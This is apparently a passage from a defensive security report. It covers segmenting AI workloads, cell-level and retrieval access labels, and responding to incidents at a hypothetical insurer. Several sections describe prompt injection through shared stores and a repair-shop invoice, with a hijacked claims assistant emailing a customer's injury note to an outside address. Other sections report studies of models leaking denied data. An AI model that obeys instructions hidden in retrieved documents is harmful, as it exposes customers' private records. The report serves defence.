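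### How far a compromise can spread

Segmentation is usually easiest to sell with a count of the connections it removes. On a flat network, each of 40 workloads can connect to the 39 others. If the insurer divides them into eight segments of five and approves 12 connections between segments, the totals are:

```
flat network          40 × 39        = 1,560 directed paths
inside the segments   8 × (5 × 4)    =   160
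between segments                     =    12
after segmentation    160 + 12       =   172
```

That is a reduction of 89%. Suppose the insurer then adds one file store that all 40 workloads can read and write. An intruder in any workload can leave a file there for any other, so all 1,560 pairs are connected again, each in two steps. The store adds only 40 write connections and 40 read connections, so a count of direct connections would come to 252, which is still a reduction of 84%.

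For ordinary software, a shared store is dangerous mainly if a program has a flaw or loads code from the store, because reading a file doesn't run it. A language model is more exposed because of prompt injection. If the complaints agent saves a summary that contains a hidden instruction, the claims assistant may follow it a week later without breaking any network rules. Document indexes, agent memories, caches and model registries can all create this kind of path between workloads. A shared package service was one such path in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

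Even without the file store, the total of 172 is misleading because it leaves out indirect routes. Workloads in the same segment can all reach each other, so one approved connection from segment A to segment B links all five workloads in A to all five in B. If all 12 approved connections run from A to B, 185 pairs are connected directly or indirectly. If eight of them form a ring through the eight segments, all 1,560 pairs are connected.

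To count indirect paths, the insurer should first list every workload and every shared service. It then draws an arrow wherever one of them can send data to another or take control of it. A program that reads from a store gets an arrow from the store to the program, even though the program opened the connection. For each workload, a short script then does the following:

```
reached = the starting workload
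repeat
    add everything that an arrow from a member of "reached" points to
until nothing new appears
```

The true total is the sum of the workloads reached from each starting point, not counting the starting point itself. Stopping the loop early shows how an attacker's reach grows with effort. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) describes metrics that work similarly, limiting an attacker to at most k steps. With the shared store, the insurer's network has 172 connected pairs at k = 1 and 1,560 at k = 2.

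The company could fix this by giving each of the eight segments its own file store. This would add no new pairs, because each store would link only workloads that can already reach each other. If the company needs a single store, it can make that store read-only for the 40 workloads and let one separate publishing program write to it. That program must not automatically accept files from the workloads, because it would then link them itself.

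The SIEM needs the same scrutiny. It receives records from everything, which poses little risk if it can't send anything back. If it can change settings or run commands as an automatic response, an intruder who controls it could reach every workload.

### What studies have measured

The gap between direct and indirect paths appears in real networks. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) analysed the segmentation rules of a university and a care provider, and compared each network with a flat version in which every machine could connect to every other.

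| | University | Care provider |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs connected by any route | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Average steps between connected machines, segmented | 2.14 | 2.17 |

At the university, an intruder willing to take extra steps could still reach about 94% of the pairs. Basta and colleagues found that the best-connected machines ran shared management services, such as the staff directory, backups and name lookups. The university had more of these, which explains its smaller improvement.

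They also used vulnerability scans to model attacks on the university's network. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack routes from about 1.6 million to 3,455 and doubled their average length from five steps to ten. The easiest attacks still took two steps, and 265 of the original 359 routes of that length remained. Estimated risk fell by only about 20% on average, because segmentation doesn't repair the flaws in the machines.

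The paper reports improvements of 60–90%, and one of its four authors works for ditno, which sells segmentation software. The figures are calculated from firewall rules and scans, and nobody tested them by attacking the networks. The comparison with a completely flat network also makes segmentation look more effective, since many companies already have some internal firewalls. The small fall in indirect reach is more convincing because it weakens the paper's case for segmentation.

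Later work has tried to control the whole route a request takes between services. *eMicro* (2026) compares ordinary checks, which look only at two neighbouring services, with policies that cover several hops. The difference matters when an intruder's request starts in the wrong place but its last steps look normal. The researchers tested attacks that misused a redirect, ran code on a service to move laterally, or came from a malicious container. For the insurer, such a policy could allow the email tool to act only on requests that began with a handler and passed through the gateway.

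Segments can also change while a system runs. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026), researchers marked three robots as infected, and a script moved them to a quarantine segment within one policy cycle. The main controller could no longer connect to an infected robot, while the healthy ones kept working. The test did not include detecting the infection, which would be the harder part.

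Published measurements of the delay come from ordinary service traffic, not AI models. *Technical Report* (2024) compares four service meshes at 3,200 requests a second and attributes the overhead to the extra hops each request makes. In *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes* (2025), sending traffic through an additional proxy added 0.3 ms on average. All the programs ran on one machine, so the delay across a real network could be longer. At that average, 20 hops would add 6 ms to the seven-second request about claim 4417, too little for a handler to notice.

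Traffic between GPUs is much more sensitive to delay. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs that share it usually exchange partial results twice per layer for each token. A model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges per token, so an extra 0.3 ms per exchange would add 48 ms per token, or almost ten seconds to a 200-token answer. Operators therefore can't put an ordinary proxy on these links.

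### How a roll-out proceeds

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends segmenting one application or environment at a time. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) describes four phases, which an organisation repeats for each group of resources. The guidance covers computer systems in general, but the phases suit AI systems well.

1. **Choose a candidate.** CISA suggests that beginners may want to start with something easy and leave the most critical systems until they have experience. The insurer might begin with the email tool, which has few connections.
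2. **Find its dependencies.** Traffic records give a first list, which the team then checks with the people who own and use the system. Records alone can miss rare connections. The model server contacts the weight store only when it starts, so a fortnight without a restart would leave that connection off the list.
3. **Choose the policy.** Small segments limit lateral movement but take more work to maintain. Larger ones are easier to manage but need more monitoring inside them.
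4. **Test and deploy it.** In permissive mode, the system allows forbidden connections but raises an alert for each one. The team corrects the policy, tries it with a pilot group, and then starts to block traffic, with a way to go back to the old policy.

One organisation in CISA's examples separated broad areas, such as users and servers, before it created smaller segments. Another moved its staff to a new access service in stages and closed the old direct route only after everyone had moved. The examples are anonymous and include no figures, so they don't show how long the work took or how many services it disrupted.

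CISA also advises organisations to work out how an intruder could bypass each type of segmentation, and to monitor any bypass they can't block. For the insurer, that means listing the shared stores and management services found in the path count.

### What Cisco built and what it only planned

Cisco's case study, last updated in August 2026, is a supplier's own account of a laboratory system in Atlanta. The system has ten servers, 16 GPUs and five models, and most of its network and security products are Cisco's. The design has five nested boundaries.

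| Boundary | Main control | State |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the company network | Firewall | Planned: installed in the rack but not configured |
| Edge of the AI system | Rules for traffic in and out | Planned |
| Cluster | Limits on administrators and on what may run | Deployed |
| Namespace | Default-deny network policy | Deployed, but without tests of forbidden connections |
| Pod and service identity | Identity-based rules, kernel monitoring, prompt checks | Deployed, with some evidence still to come |

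Cisco writes that a compromised pod would have to cross all five boundaries to get data out to the internet, but that describes the finished design. The system as built lacked the two outer boundaries and had a temporary bypass in place of the firewall.

The missing test at the namespace boundary is more surprising, because it would be easy to run. Cisco had defined one trial in which a pod in a new namespace tries to reach a model before anyone has given it permission, and another in which an intruder tries to move laterally, but it had not recorded results for either. Until it records them, the case study is good evidence that the parts can run together but weak evidence that they contain an attack.

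The layout may also have an indirect path of the kind counted above. Cisco gives the two clusters separate networks for data traffic but lists the same address range for both clusters' machines. If those machines share one physical or virtual network with no further rules, an intruder who escaped from a container in one cluster could try to reach the other through that network.

The software inspects the user's prompt before the system adds passages from the document store, so a hostile passage reaches the model uninspected. No network boundary would close this gap. Cisco plans to add a check after retrieval, but for now it relies on inspecting the model's answer.

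To its credit, Cisco discloses nearly all of this. Buyers should ask other suppliers to distinguish likewise between what they have tested, what they have only installed and what they plan to build.

### Practical objections

Firewall rules based on network addresses are a poor fit for short-lived AI workloads. A container that handles one request may exist for seven seconds, and another program may then receive its address. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) lists two alternatives, rules for groups of devices and rules for labels. Cilium uses labels to calculate an identity for each pod, so a new copy of the claims assistant gets the right rules whatever its address. Anyone who can change the labels can also change the segment, so the insurer has to guard that permission as carefully as the firewall.

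Agents also gain and lose tools frequently, and each new tool may need a new connection. If approval takes two weeks, developers will ask for a broad exception and probably get it. CISA advises defining and testing network policies as part of releasing an application. A developer who adds a vehicle-history service would submit the tool and its single egress rule together for approval. The alternative is to send all tool traffic through one gateway, which keeps the network rules stable but gives an intruder at the gateway access to every tool.

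The objection about GPU links is harder to answer. Chips in one server can exchange data over direct connections that never touch the network. Between servers, remote direct memory access lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the operating system. That traffic bypasses controls in the kernel, including Cilium's. Cisco avoided the problem by leaving its high-speed links between GPU servers unused and fitting its largest model on two chips in one server.

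An operator that needs those links should treat all the connected chips as one segment and give the whole group to one tenant at a time. Network switches can still separate one group from another. Dedicating a group to one tenant wastes capacity when the tenant needs only part of it, but if tenants shared a group, the insurer's usual tools could neither enforce nor monitor the separation between them.

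Finally, a wrong rule can break a working service. If the claims assistant loses its connection to the database on the morning after a storm, the outage may harm the insurer more that day than any likely attack would. Permissive mode and a tested rollback procedure reduce this risk considerably. But permissive mode blocks nothing, and teams that fear an outage can leave a policy in it for years. When the trial begins, the insurer should set an enforcement date that falls after at least one restart of the model server and one month-end.

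## How does cell-level security limit what a model can read?

The claims assistant needs a connection to the claims database to do its job, so segmentation can't block that connection. Rules attached to the data determine what the assistant can read once connected. Cell-level security applies those rules to each value before any data enters the model's input.

### A label on every value

Apache Accumulo is an open-source database that stores each value as a separate key-value pair. Apache Accumulo's *Authorizations* explains that every key includes a security label. Part of claim 4417 might look like this:

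```
row          column       label            value
claim-4417   amount       claims           3,200
claim-4417   diagnosis    claims&medical   neck injury
claim-4417   fraud_note   fraud|audit      invoice resembles claim 3902
```

The label is a logical condition, or label expression, in which `&` means "and" and `|` means "or". The list of labels that a reader holds for a query is the authorisation set. A query goes through four steps:

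1. The program starts a scan and passes an authorisation set, such as {claims, medical}.
2. Accumulo checks that the program's account holds every label in the set. If it doesn't, the scan fails with an error.
3. The server tests each pair's expression against the set.
4. It returns the pairs that pass and leaves out the rest.

Here the program gets the amount and the diagnosis, and nothing in the result reveals that a fraud note exists.

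The rules for writing are less strict than those for reading. By default, a user can write a value under a label they don't hold. Administrators can forbid this for a table, but the restriction doesn't cover bulk imports, so an insurer that loads new claims in bulk every night would have to check those labels itself.

HBase, a similar open-source database, added cell labels later. Purtell, an HBase developer then at Intel, explained the idea in 2013 by comparing labels with access control lists. A list names the people who may use an object, while a label describes how sensitive the data is, and a separate rule determines who may use it. The insurer can therefore give a new handler the right labels without changing any cells.

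HBase also has a "not" operator. Purtell's example, `( secret | topsecret ) & !probationary`, admits holders of either clearance unless they are on probation. With "not", removing a label from a reader's authorisation set can reveal cells, which cannot happen with only "and" and "or". According to Apache HBase's *Securing Access To Your Data*, the default software builds this set from the labels a program passes, which may be only some of those its user holds. A program that left out "probationary" could then read cells its user should not see. Purtell expected that an outside service might supply such labels from employment records, which would be safer.

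### Cell rules in a relational database

Most insurers probably keep their claims in a relational database and would rather add rules to it than move to Accumulo. Oracle (2026) describes a product for this, Deep Data Security, which can restrict rows, columns and single cells. In Oracle's example, managers can change the salaries of the people who report to them but not their own. The insurer's rules might be:

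```
handlers       may read  amount      on claims of the type they handle
handlers       may read  diagnosis   on those claims, if cleared for medical data
investigators  may read  fraud_note  on every claim
```

The database rewrites each query to apply the rules, so they apply equally to queries written by models and by people. It refuses any access that no rule grants, and a user with several roles gets everything that any of those roles allows.

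| | Accumulo | HBase | Oracle Deep Data Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is | With each value | With each value | In central policies |
| What it can express | And, or | And, or, not | Conditions in SQL, the database's query language |
| What replaces a hidden value | Nothing | Nothing | A blank (NULL) |
| If a program claims labels its user lacks | Error | HBase ignores them | Doesn't arise, since signed tokens supply the roles |

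If the database hides the diagnosis by returning a blank, the assistant may tell the handler that nobody was hurt. Oracle provides functions that distinguish hidden values from real blanks, so the gateway could put the word "withheld" in the model's input instead. That works for the diagnosis, but the gateway should leave no sign of the fraud note, because "withheld" would warn a dishonest handler that an investigation exists.

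Central rules are easier to change because one edit covers every claim. Changing the access list on an HBase cell requires rewriting the cell and any older versions that are still visible. Labels are better for exceptions. If one letter in a thousand is unusually sensitive, a clerk can label it, whereas a rule needs a condition that identifies it. Oracle's document is a supplier's account and gives no measurements of leakage or speed.

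### When the user and the agent hold different labels

The assistant acts for a handler, and under delegation it may do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose the handler holds the labels {claims, medical} and the assistant holds {claims, fraud}. The insurer could combine the two sets by keeping only the labels they share (the intersection) or by keeping all of them (the union).

| Cell | Expression | Handler alone | Assistant alone | Intersection: {claims} | Union: {claims, medical, fraud} |
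|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis | claims AND medical | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fraud note | fraud OR audit | No | Yes | No | Yes |

With the intersection of the assistant's and the handler's permissions, the assistant can read only the amount, while with the union it can read all three cells. The union is dangerous because the assistant could repeat the fraud note to a handler who has no right to it. The union can also reveal a cell that neither party could read alone, such as one labelled "medical AND fraud".

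Oracle supports pooling the user's and the agent's access for some tasks. For example, a sales representative's analysis can combine customer records from the representative's territory with pricing rules that only the agent may read. Pooling is reasonable if a leak of the agent's extra data would do little harm, which isn't true of fraud notes.

As long as the expressions contain no "not", the intersection never reveals a cell that either party may not read, but it can hide a cell that both may read. Suppose the handler holds {claims, audit} instead. The handler can read the fraud note through "audit" and the assistant can read it through "fraud", but the only label they share is "claims", so the intersection hides the note. The same happens with any cell labelled "x OR y" if one party holds only x and the other only y.

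The solution is to evaluate the expression twice instead of combining the sets:

```
SHOW the cell
WHEN the expression is true for the handler's labels
AND  the expression is true for the assistant's labels
```

This also fixes the problem with "not", because a probationary handler fails the first test whatever authorisations the assistant holds. Accumulo accepts one authorisation set per scan, so the gateway would have to run two scans and keep only the cells that appear in both. That roughly doubles the amount of data read, and the gateway must finish the comparison before it passes anything to the model.

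### How labels carry over to retrieval

Much of what the claims assistant reads comes from the document index, not the database. The index splits documents into passages and stores an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. A search converts the question into an embedding and returns the nearest passages. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that this ranks passages by relevance, regardless of permission, so a confidential medical report can rank first for a handler who isn't allowed to read it.

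Each passage therefore needs a label, normally inherited from its source. Carlay, in *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, describes extending a public agency's existing classification scheme to passages, so that searches returned only those within the reader's clearance. He also advises limiting who can relabel passages, since anyone who can lower a label can expose the text to readers who weren't cleared for it. Long documents are harder to label. If one paragraph of a 20-page claim file is medical, labelling the whole file "claims AND medical" hides the other 19 pages from readers cleared only for claims. Labelling each section before splitting the file avoids this, but a passage that spans two sections needs the access conditions of both.

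The embeddings need protection as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that attackers can recover approximate text from an embedding even when the index doesn't store the text itself. An insurer that restricts access to its letters but not to their embeddings could therefore still expose what the letters say.

#### Filtering before or after the search

A post-filtering system retrieves the passages nearest to the query, then removes those the handler may not read. Suppose a handler may read one passage in 50 and the search returns ten. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that the handler can read none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The search would have to fetch 500 passages to yield ten readable ones on average. Handlers mostly ask about their own work, so in practice they would be able to read more of the results, but the problem gets worse as the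 index grows. Arceo and Narsing measured what share of the five best permitted passages such a system found. The share fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 10% in an index of 1,000 and 0.2% in an index of 50,000, even though the system fetched five times as many passages as it needed.

Tests of late filtering, which retrieves text first and removes unauthorised passages afterwards, have produced seemingly contradictory results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a test in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, whereas Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing. The two tests probably count different things, since a late filter always handles forbidden passages but needn't pass them on. Late filtering still leaves less room for error, because a bug in the filter releases text that the program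 has already fetched.

With early filtering, the search considers only permitted passages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends it where possible, so that documents a user can't read don't affect that user's results. Otherwise, a handler who asks about a repair shop and gets two passages instead of the usual ten could guess that the other eight exist. Some databases can apply the filter inside the search, and Arceo and Narsing recommend these for production.

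Another option is a separate index for each role, which is fast but stores shared passages several times. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, propose a compromise. They group passages by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copy or merge groups until they reach a storage limit. In their own tests, this was 2 to 6 times faster than one earlier method and 9 to 43 times faster than another. They note that filtering a single index is more efficient for users who can read most of the collection. The method assumes that a user needs only one of a passage's roles to read it, so the insurer would have to define "claims AND medical" as a separate role.

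Access to structured data also needs to be checked early. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates whether a user may access a particular person or company from which business area and fields they may see, and recommends checking access to the person or company before the system offers the user a choice of matches. Without that check, a motor handler who asks about "the Moss claim" might be offered "Jo Moss, motor, or Daniel Moss, injury?" and learn about an injury claim without opening it.

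#### Stale permissions and shared caches

Labels in the index are copies, so they can go out of date. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's record and the matching update to its embedding when the two were in separate systems. Keeping both in one database and updating them together removed the gap. A few milliseconds hardly matter for the claims assistant, but many companies copy permissions on a schedule. If the insurer did so every night, a letter restricted at nine in the morning would stay readable until that night's update. A user's labels can also go out of date. If a handler leaves the medical team at ten and their sign-in token lasts an hour, they may keep medical access until eleven.

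Attackers can also recover text from deleted documents. Liu and colleagues describe research in which embeddings marked as deleted remained in the index, and attackers could turn them back into text until the operator rebuilt the index.

Caches can bypass the check. Suppose a handler with medical clearance asks what is holding up claim 4417, and the gateway saves the answer. If a handler without that clearance then asks the same question and gets the saved answer, the database never checks the second handler's clearance. The gateway should store each answer with the labels of the user and agent who received it, and reuse it only if both sets match and no relevant label has changed. Arceo and Narsing raise the same concern about cached tool results and long conversations. If a handler loses medical access halfway through a conversation, the diagnosis is still in the conversation history, so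 the gateway has to check the history again before every model run.

### What label should a summary carry?

Suppose the assistant writes a summary of claim 4417 from all three cells and saves it. To read the summary safely, a person must be allowed to read each source, so its label is all the source labels joined by "and":

```
claims & (claims & medical) & (fraud | audit)
  =  claims & medical & (fraud | audit)
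```

Neither the handler with {claims, medical} nor the assistant with {claims, fraud} can read this summary. The label should cover everything in the model's input, including cells the summary doesn't mention, because a sentence such as "we recommend delaying payment" can reflect the fraud note without quoting it.

Restricted facts can still leak when a model rewords them. Liu and colleagues tested this with 192 documents and a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The filter eliminated long copied passages, but a program that could ask three questions and adapt to the answers still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model and 32% from another.

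If applied strictly, the rule makes derived text more and more restricted. A weekly report on 200 claims would carry the labels of all 200, and perhaps nobody at the insurer is cleared for all of them. When the model replies to one handler, the gateway can avoid this problem by giving the model only cells that the handler may read. For stored reports, the insurer could produce a separate version for each group of readers. It could also let a fixed program compute harmless totals, such as the number of delayed claims, and give those a lower label. Oracle supports such programs, which use higher privileges for one calculation without exposing the underlying records. The model should never choose the label, because a hostile document could influence its choice.

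When a program appends to an HBase cell that has an access list, the old list still applies unless the program supplies a new one. If the assistant added a diagnosis to a general notes cell without a new list, everyone who could read the notes could also read the diagnosis.

### What experiments have measured

Researchers have tested access control in retrieval mostly on small or artificial collections.

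| Work | Data | Access check | Result | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | 300 synthetic documents, three tenants | Server filters by owner | Leaks in 98–100% of probes without the filter, none with it | About 19 ms |
| *Beyond Similarity Search* | 1,000 simulated queries | Filter in the application, or rules in the database | 0.2% leaked with the first, none with the second | Not given here |
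| Chen and Taipalus | 16,412 medical questions and answers | Filter by role and question type | Answer correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.56 | Not measured |
| Yesil and colleagues | 167 research posters | A language model infers the label | 93% of decisions correct | Not given here |

Arceo and Narsing's filter also stopped all 90 of their prompt injection attempts. The forbidden passages never reached the model, so no wording could extract them. Without the filter, 62–80% of the attempts retrieved another tenant's data. The probes had a leak rate of nearly 100% because they asked for other tenants' documents, which a search with no access check will return. The filter's zero leak rate depends on every document having the right owner, which the researchers assumed. The filter adds negligible delay compared with the assistant's seven-second response.

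The 0.2% leak rate in *Beyond Similarity Search* comes from two leaks in 1,000 queries. At that rate, the insurer would have 400 leaks a day if each of its 200,000 daily sessions ran one search. But the leaks came from simulated bugs, and two leaks against none is too small a difference to prove that one design is safer. The better argument for putting rules in the database is that one set covers every application, while each application's own filter can have its own bugs.

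Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, show that access filters needn't make answers worse. On 500 sampled questions, their filter also raised the share of retrieved text that was relevant from 0.89 to 0.95. The gain probably comes from sorting by topic, because the filter also removes passages of the wrong question type. They demonstrate the access control only with examples, and in one of these a patient receives information about symptoms, which their policy reserves for doctors.

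Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues, in *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid manual labelling by having a language model infer each poster's owner and security level from its text and logos. Accuracy was 92% for text and 78% for images. An error rate of 7% would be far too high for the insurer, with 7,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000, though some of those would be unnecessary refusals. Inferred labels are more useful as suggestions for a clerk to confirm. Liu and colleagues report a larger comparison in which a language-model filter also did slightly worse than a simple fixed one.

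Putting the labels in the prompt and relying on the model to follow them works badly. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, marked each item in the model's input as allowed or denied. The models still disclosed between 71% and 99% of the denied items, and larger models did no better. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that write database queries and found that those that leaked less refused more legitimate requests. *Permit* (2026) adjusts the model's internal state according to the user's permissions. This reduced leakage from 9% with prompt instructions to zero on one model, and from 42% to 2.5% on another. Even 2.5% is far too much when a database check can withhold the value altogether.

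Buyers have reason to discount the whole literature somewhat. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 92% reported that their method improved protection, and nearly all tested their own defence against attacks they had set up. Only 16 considered an authorised user who tries to extract too much, the main threat that cell labels are meant to address at the insurer.

### What labels can't control

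#### Inference from permitted values

A handler without medical clearance may still see a payment to a physiotherapist, three months of lost wages and a letter about a neck brace. A model can combine these in seconds and state the diagnosis, even though it read only permitted values. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model generates once it has its context. The review describes a second filter that checks individual entities, such as people and places, in the retrieved text before it enters the input. This filter would catch a name, but it would probably miss a pattern spread over three records that are harmless on their own.

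Totals can also reveal single values. Suppose the handler may see medical payments only as totals:

```
12 claims, including 4417     £84,000
the same claims without 4417  £71,500
difference                    £12,500
```

Both totals cover more than ten people, but together they reveal the medical payment on one claim. The insurer could refuse queries that overlap too much or add small random errors to the totals. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several ways to add such errors and warns that privacy controls often reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. A person could do this subtraction by hand, but an agent can try thousands of combinations, which is another reason to limit its queries.

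Labels also control only what a model reads, not where it sends the data afterwards. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, showed this limitation.

#### Wrong labels

The database enforces whatever label a value carries, even if the label is wrong. If the insurer has two million labelled values and one in 1,000 has a label that is too permissive, 2,000 values are exposed, and no alert will fire because every read is authorised. HBase checks only that a label expression is well formed, and according to its documentation there is currently no way to find out which labels a cell carries. The insurer would have to keep its own record of every label to audit them. New data should start with the most restrictive label that applies, because handlers will complain if they can't open a file but may never mention that they can see too much.

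#### Accounts that skip the check

Apache HBase doesn't apply labels to superusers, and its global administrators can grant themselves access to any table. Anyone who can read the database's files directly also bypasses the labels, unless the files are encrypted.

Ordinary applications often have the same power. Apache Accumulo is designed so that an application with many users doesn't need a database account for each of them. The application uses one account that holds every label any user might need, and passes the right subset with each query. The check in step 2 then offers little protection. If a bug in the gateway passes the full set of labels, the account is allowed to use them all, and Accumulo will return the full row. The gateway should take each user's labels from the sign-in service and never from the model's output.

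Carlay recommends that the database itself verify the user and treat the service account only as a means of connection. Oracle's product works this way but lets administrators exempt older applications from the rules. This allows a gradual roll-out, but if the claims assistant can call an exempt application as a tool, it can read whatever that application reads.

#### Facts in the weights

If the insurer trains a model on old claim files, the model may repeat a customer's diagnosis without reading any cell, so there is no label to check. Arceo and Narsing exclude this case from their guarantees. They note that a separate model for each tenant would solve the problem, but consider that too costly at scale.

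The insurer can avoid the problem by training only on text that every user of the model may read, and leaving everything else in the database, where labels control access. If it has already trained on restricted files, it should treat the model as if it carried all their labels joined by "and", and give access only to people who satisfy every label. Deleting the files afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

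## What happens after an alert?

Access rules and labels limit what an attack on the claims assistant can reach. Some attacks will still get through, and the damage then depends on how fast the insurer responds. Suppose handler 311, who has medical clearance, asks the assistant to work through a list of delayed injury claims. At 14:01 the assistant reads a repair shop's invoice with a hidden instruction and emails a customer's injury note to an outside address, which is possible because the insurer hasn't yet restricted emails to the address on file. At 14:02 the SIEM raises the alert "medical data may have left".

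After an alert, the security team has to confirm the incident, identify the agent and its user, contain the damage, save the evidence, remove the cause, restore the service and report what happened. These tasks overlap. Microsoft advises teams to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard US guidance on incident response. It replaced a 2012 version written when most responses took a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. It leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often, and it wasn't written for AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project under the standards body OASIS, adapts the same sequence to AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

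### Confirming the alert and finding its source

The analyst first checks that the incident is real and estimates its severity. The gateway and the mail server both recorded the email, and the recipient is not in the claim file. The analyst then uses the trace to identify the handler, agent, credential and invoice.

Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the data affected, how far the attack has progressed and whether the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. This alert should go ahead of a series of failed logins, because nobody can recall an email once an outside server has accepted it.

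Some AI failures don't fit the usual definition of a security incident, which requires a threat to information or systems, or a breach of security law or policy. For example, an assistant that promises a payment the insurer doesn't owe might not qualify. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) therefore defines an AI incident separately, as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical or safety standards by more than an organisation or society will tolerate. It adds that many AI incidents first look like ordinary security incidents. The same team should probably receive both kinds, because at 14:02 nobody knows whether an attacker, a faulty update or a badly worded request caused the email.

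The analyst then searches for other sessions that received the invoice and finds ten copies of the assistant, each working through a list for a different handler. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search at this stage can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody checked.

### How much can an agent do in half an hour?

Each copy takes about three actions a minute. With illustrative times for each stage, the response might go like this:

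| Stage | Ends at | Actions by one agent | Actions by ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records reach the SIEM and the rule fires | 14:02 | 3 | 30 |
| The alert waits in the queue | 14:16 | 45 | 450 |
| An analyst confirms it | 14:26 | 75 | 750 |
| The analyst finds someone who may order a stop | 14:31 | 90 | 900 |

If each claim takes three actions (a document search, a lookup and an email), 900 actions could expose 300 customers. The limit of 40 claims an hour wouldn't prevent this, because each agent has read only 30. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise warns that AI incidents scale quickly once a model has access to email and files.

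The analyst's work takes only ten of the thirty minutes. Paging someone immediately for severe alerts would remove the 14-minute wait and prevent 420 actions. Letting the analyst order the stop would prevent another 150. An automatic response ten seconds after the alert would limit the total to about 35 actions, if it covered all ten agents.

### Containment steps and what they break

The narrowest containment step interrupts one handler, and the widest ones affect every agent that uses the model.

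| Step | What it breaks | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | One handler's conversation | The hostile invoice and the nine other agents |
| Block one tool, here email | Handlers must write their own emails | The agents' access to claims |
| Revoke a credential | Every program that uses it | Access through other credentials |
| Close the segment's egress | All outgoing traffic from the segment, including legitimate emails | Connections inside the network |
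| Stop the agent | The assistant, for every handler | Other agents that read the same invoice |
| Withdraw the model | Every agent that runs on it, including the complaints agent | Stolen credentials and hostile documents |
| Return to an earlier version | Improvements since then, perhaps including security fixes | Any weakness the old version shares |

For this alert, the insurer should block the email tool for all copies of the assistant and then end the ten sessions. The block stops the leak everywhere, while handlers can still look up claims. Ending a session must also cancel its waiting tool calls and stop any agents it delegated work to, or some of the work will continue.

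Revoking a program's credential may not end its access. The insurer's lookup credentials expire after 60 seconds anyway, and its identity software replaces certificates automatically, so an administrator has to remove the program's right to get new credentials.

Rolling back to an earlier model version would be a poor remedy here, because that version would probably follow the hidden instruction too. A rollback makes more sense when the problem began with an update. The NSA recommends preparing automated rollbacks for that case, so that an organisation can quickly return to the last known good state. It also recommends having a way to disconnect all incoming connections to the model in a major incident.

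An analyst who is unsure can slow the agents down to have more time to decide. Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI both list throttling as a containment option. If the SIEM limited each agent to one action every five minutes from 14:02, the ten agents would take about 90 actions by 14:31 instead of 900.

To gather evidence, some teams let an attacker continue in an isolated copy of the system. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department first and warn that delaying containment can be dangerous. Because the insurer's agents email customer records every minute, it would need to be sure that the isolated copy held no real data and had no route out.

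Each step also needs an end date. Nelson and colleagues distinguish emergency measures that last hours, temporary ones that might last two weeks, and permanent fixes. Without a date, a block on email could stay in place long after people have forgotten the reason for it.

### Automatic or human-approved response?

Official guidance supports some automation. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic measures such as halting an infected container, but also want staff to be able to choose containment actions manually. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

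Automation speeds up the response to an alert, but its main drawback is that it also acts on false alerts. If every alert stopped the whole assistant for half an hour, 24 false alerts a day could take it offline for 12 hours. If each alert ended only one session, the same false alerts would interrupt 24 of the day's 200,000 sessions.

A rough calculation helps to decide which steps to automate. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, H the loss avoided by acting half an hour sooner, and C the cost of acting on a false alert. Automatic action is worthwhile on average when

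p × H > (1 − p) × C

which means when p is above C / (C + H). Suppose that interrupting a session costs £10 and that stopping one hijacked agent early saves £50,000.

```
end one session           10 / (10 + 50,000)             ≈ 0.02%
stop the whole assistant  100,000 / (100,000 + 50,000)   ≈ 67%
```

A full stop would cost £100,000 if it interrupted 10,000 sessions in a busy half-hour. If about half of the alerts are real, the insurer should automate the first step but not the second. If ten agents were hijacked, a full stop would save £500,000 and the threshold would fall to 17%, low enough to justify it. But ending only those ten sessions would prevent the same loss and cost £100.

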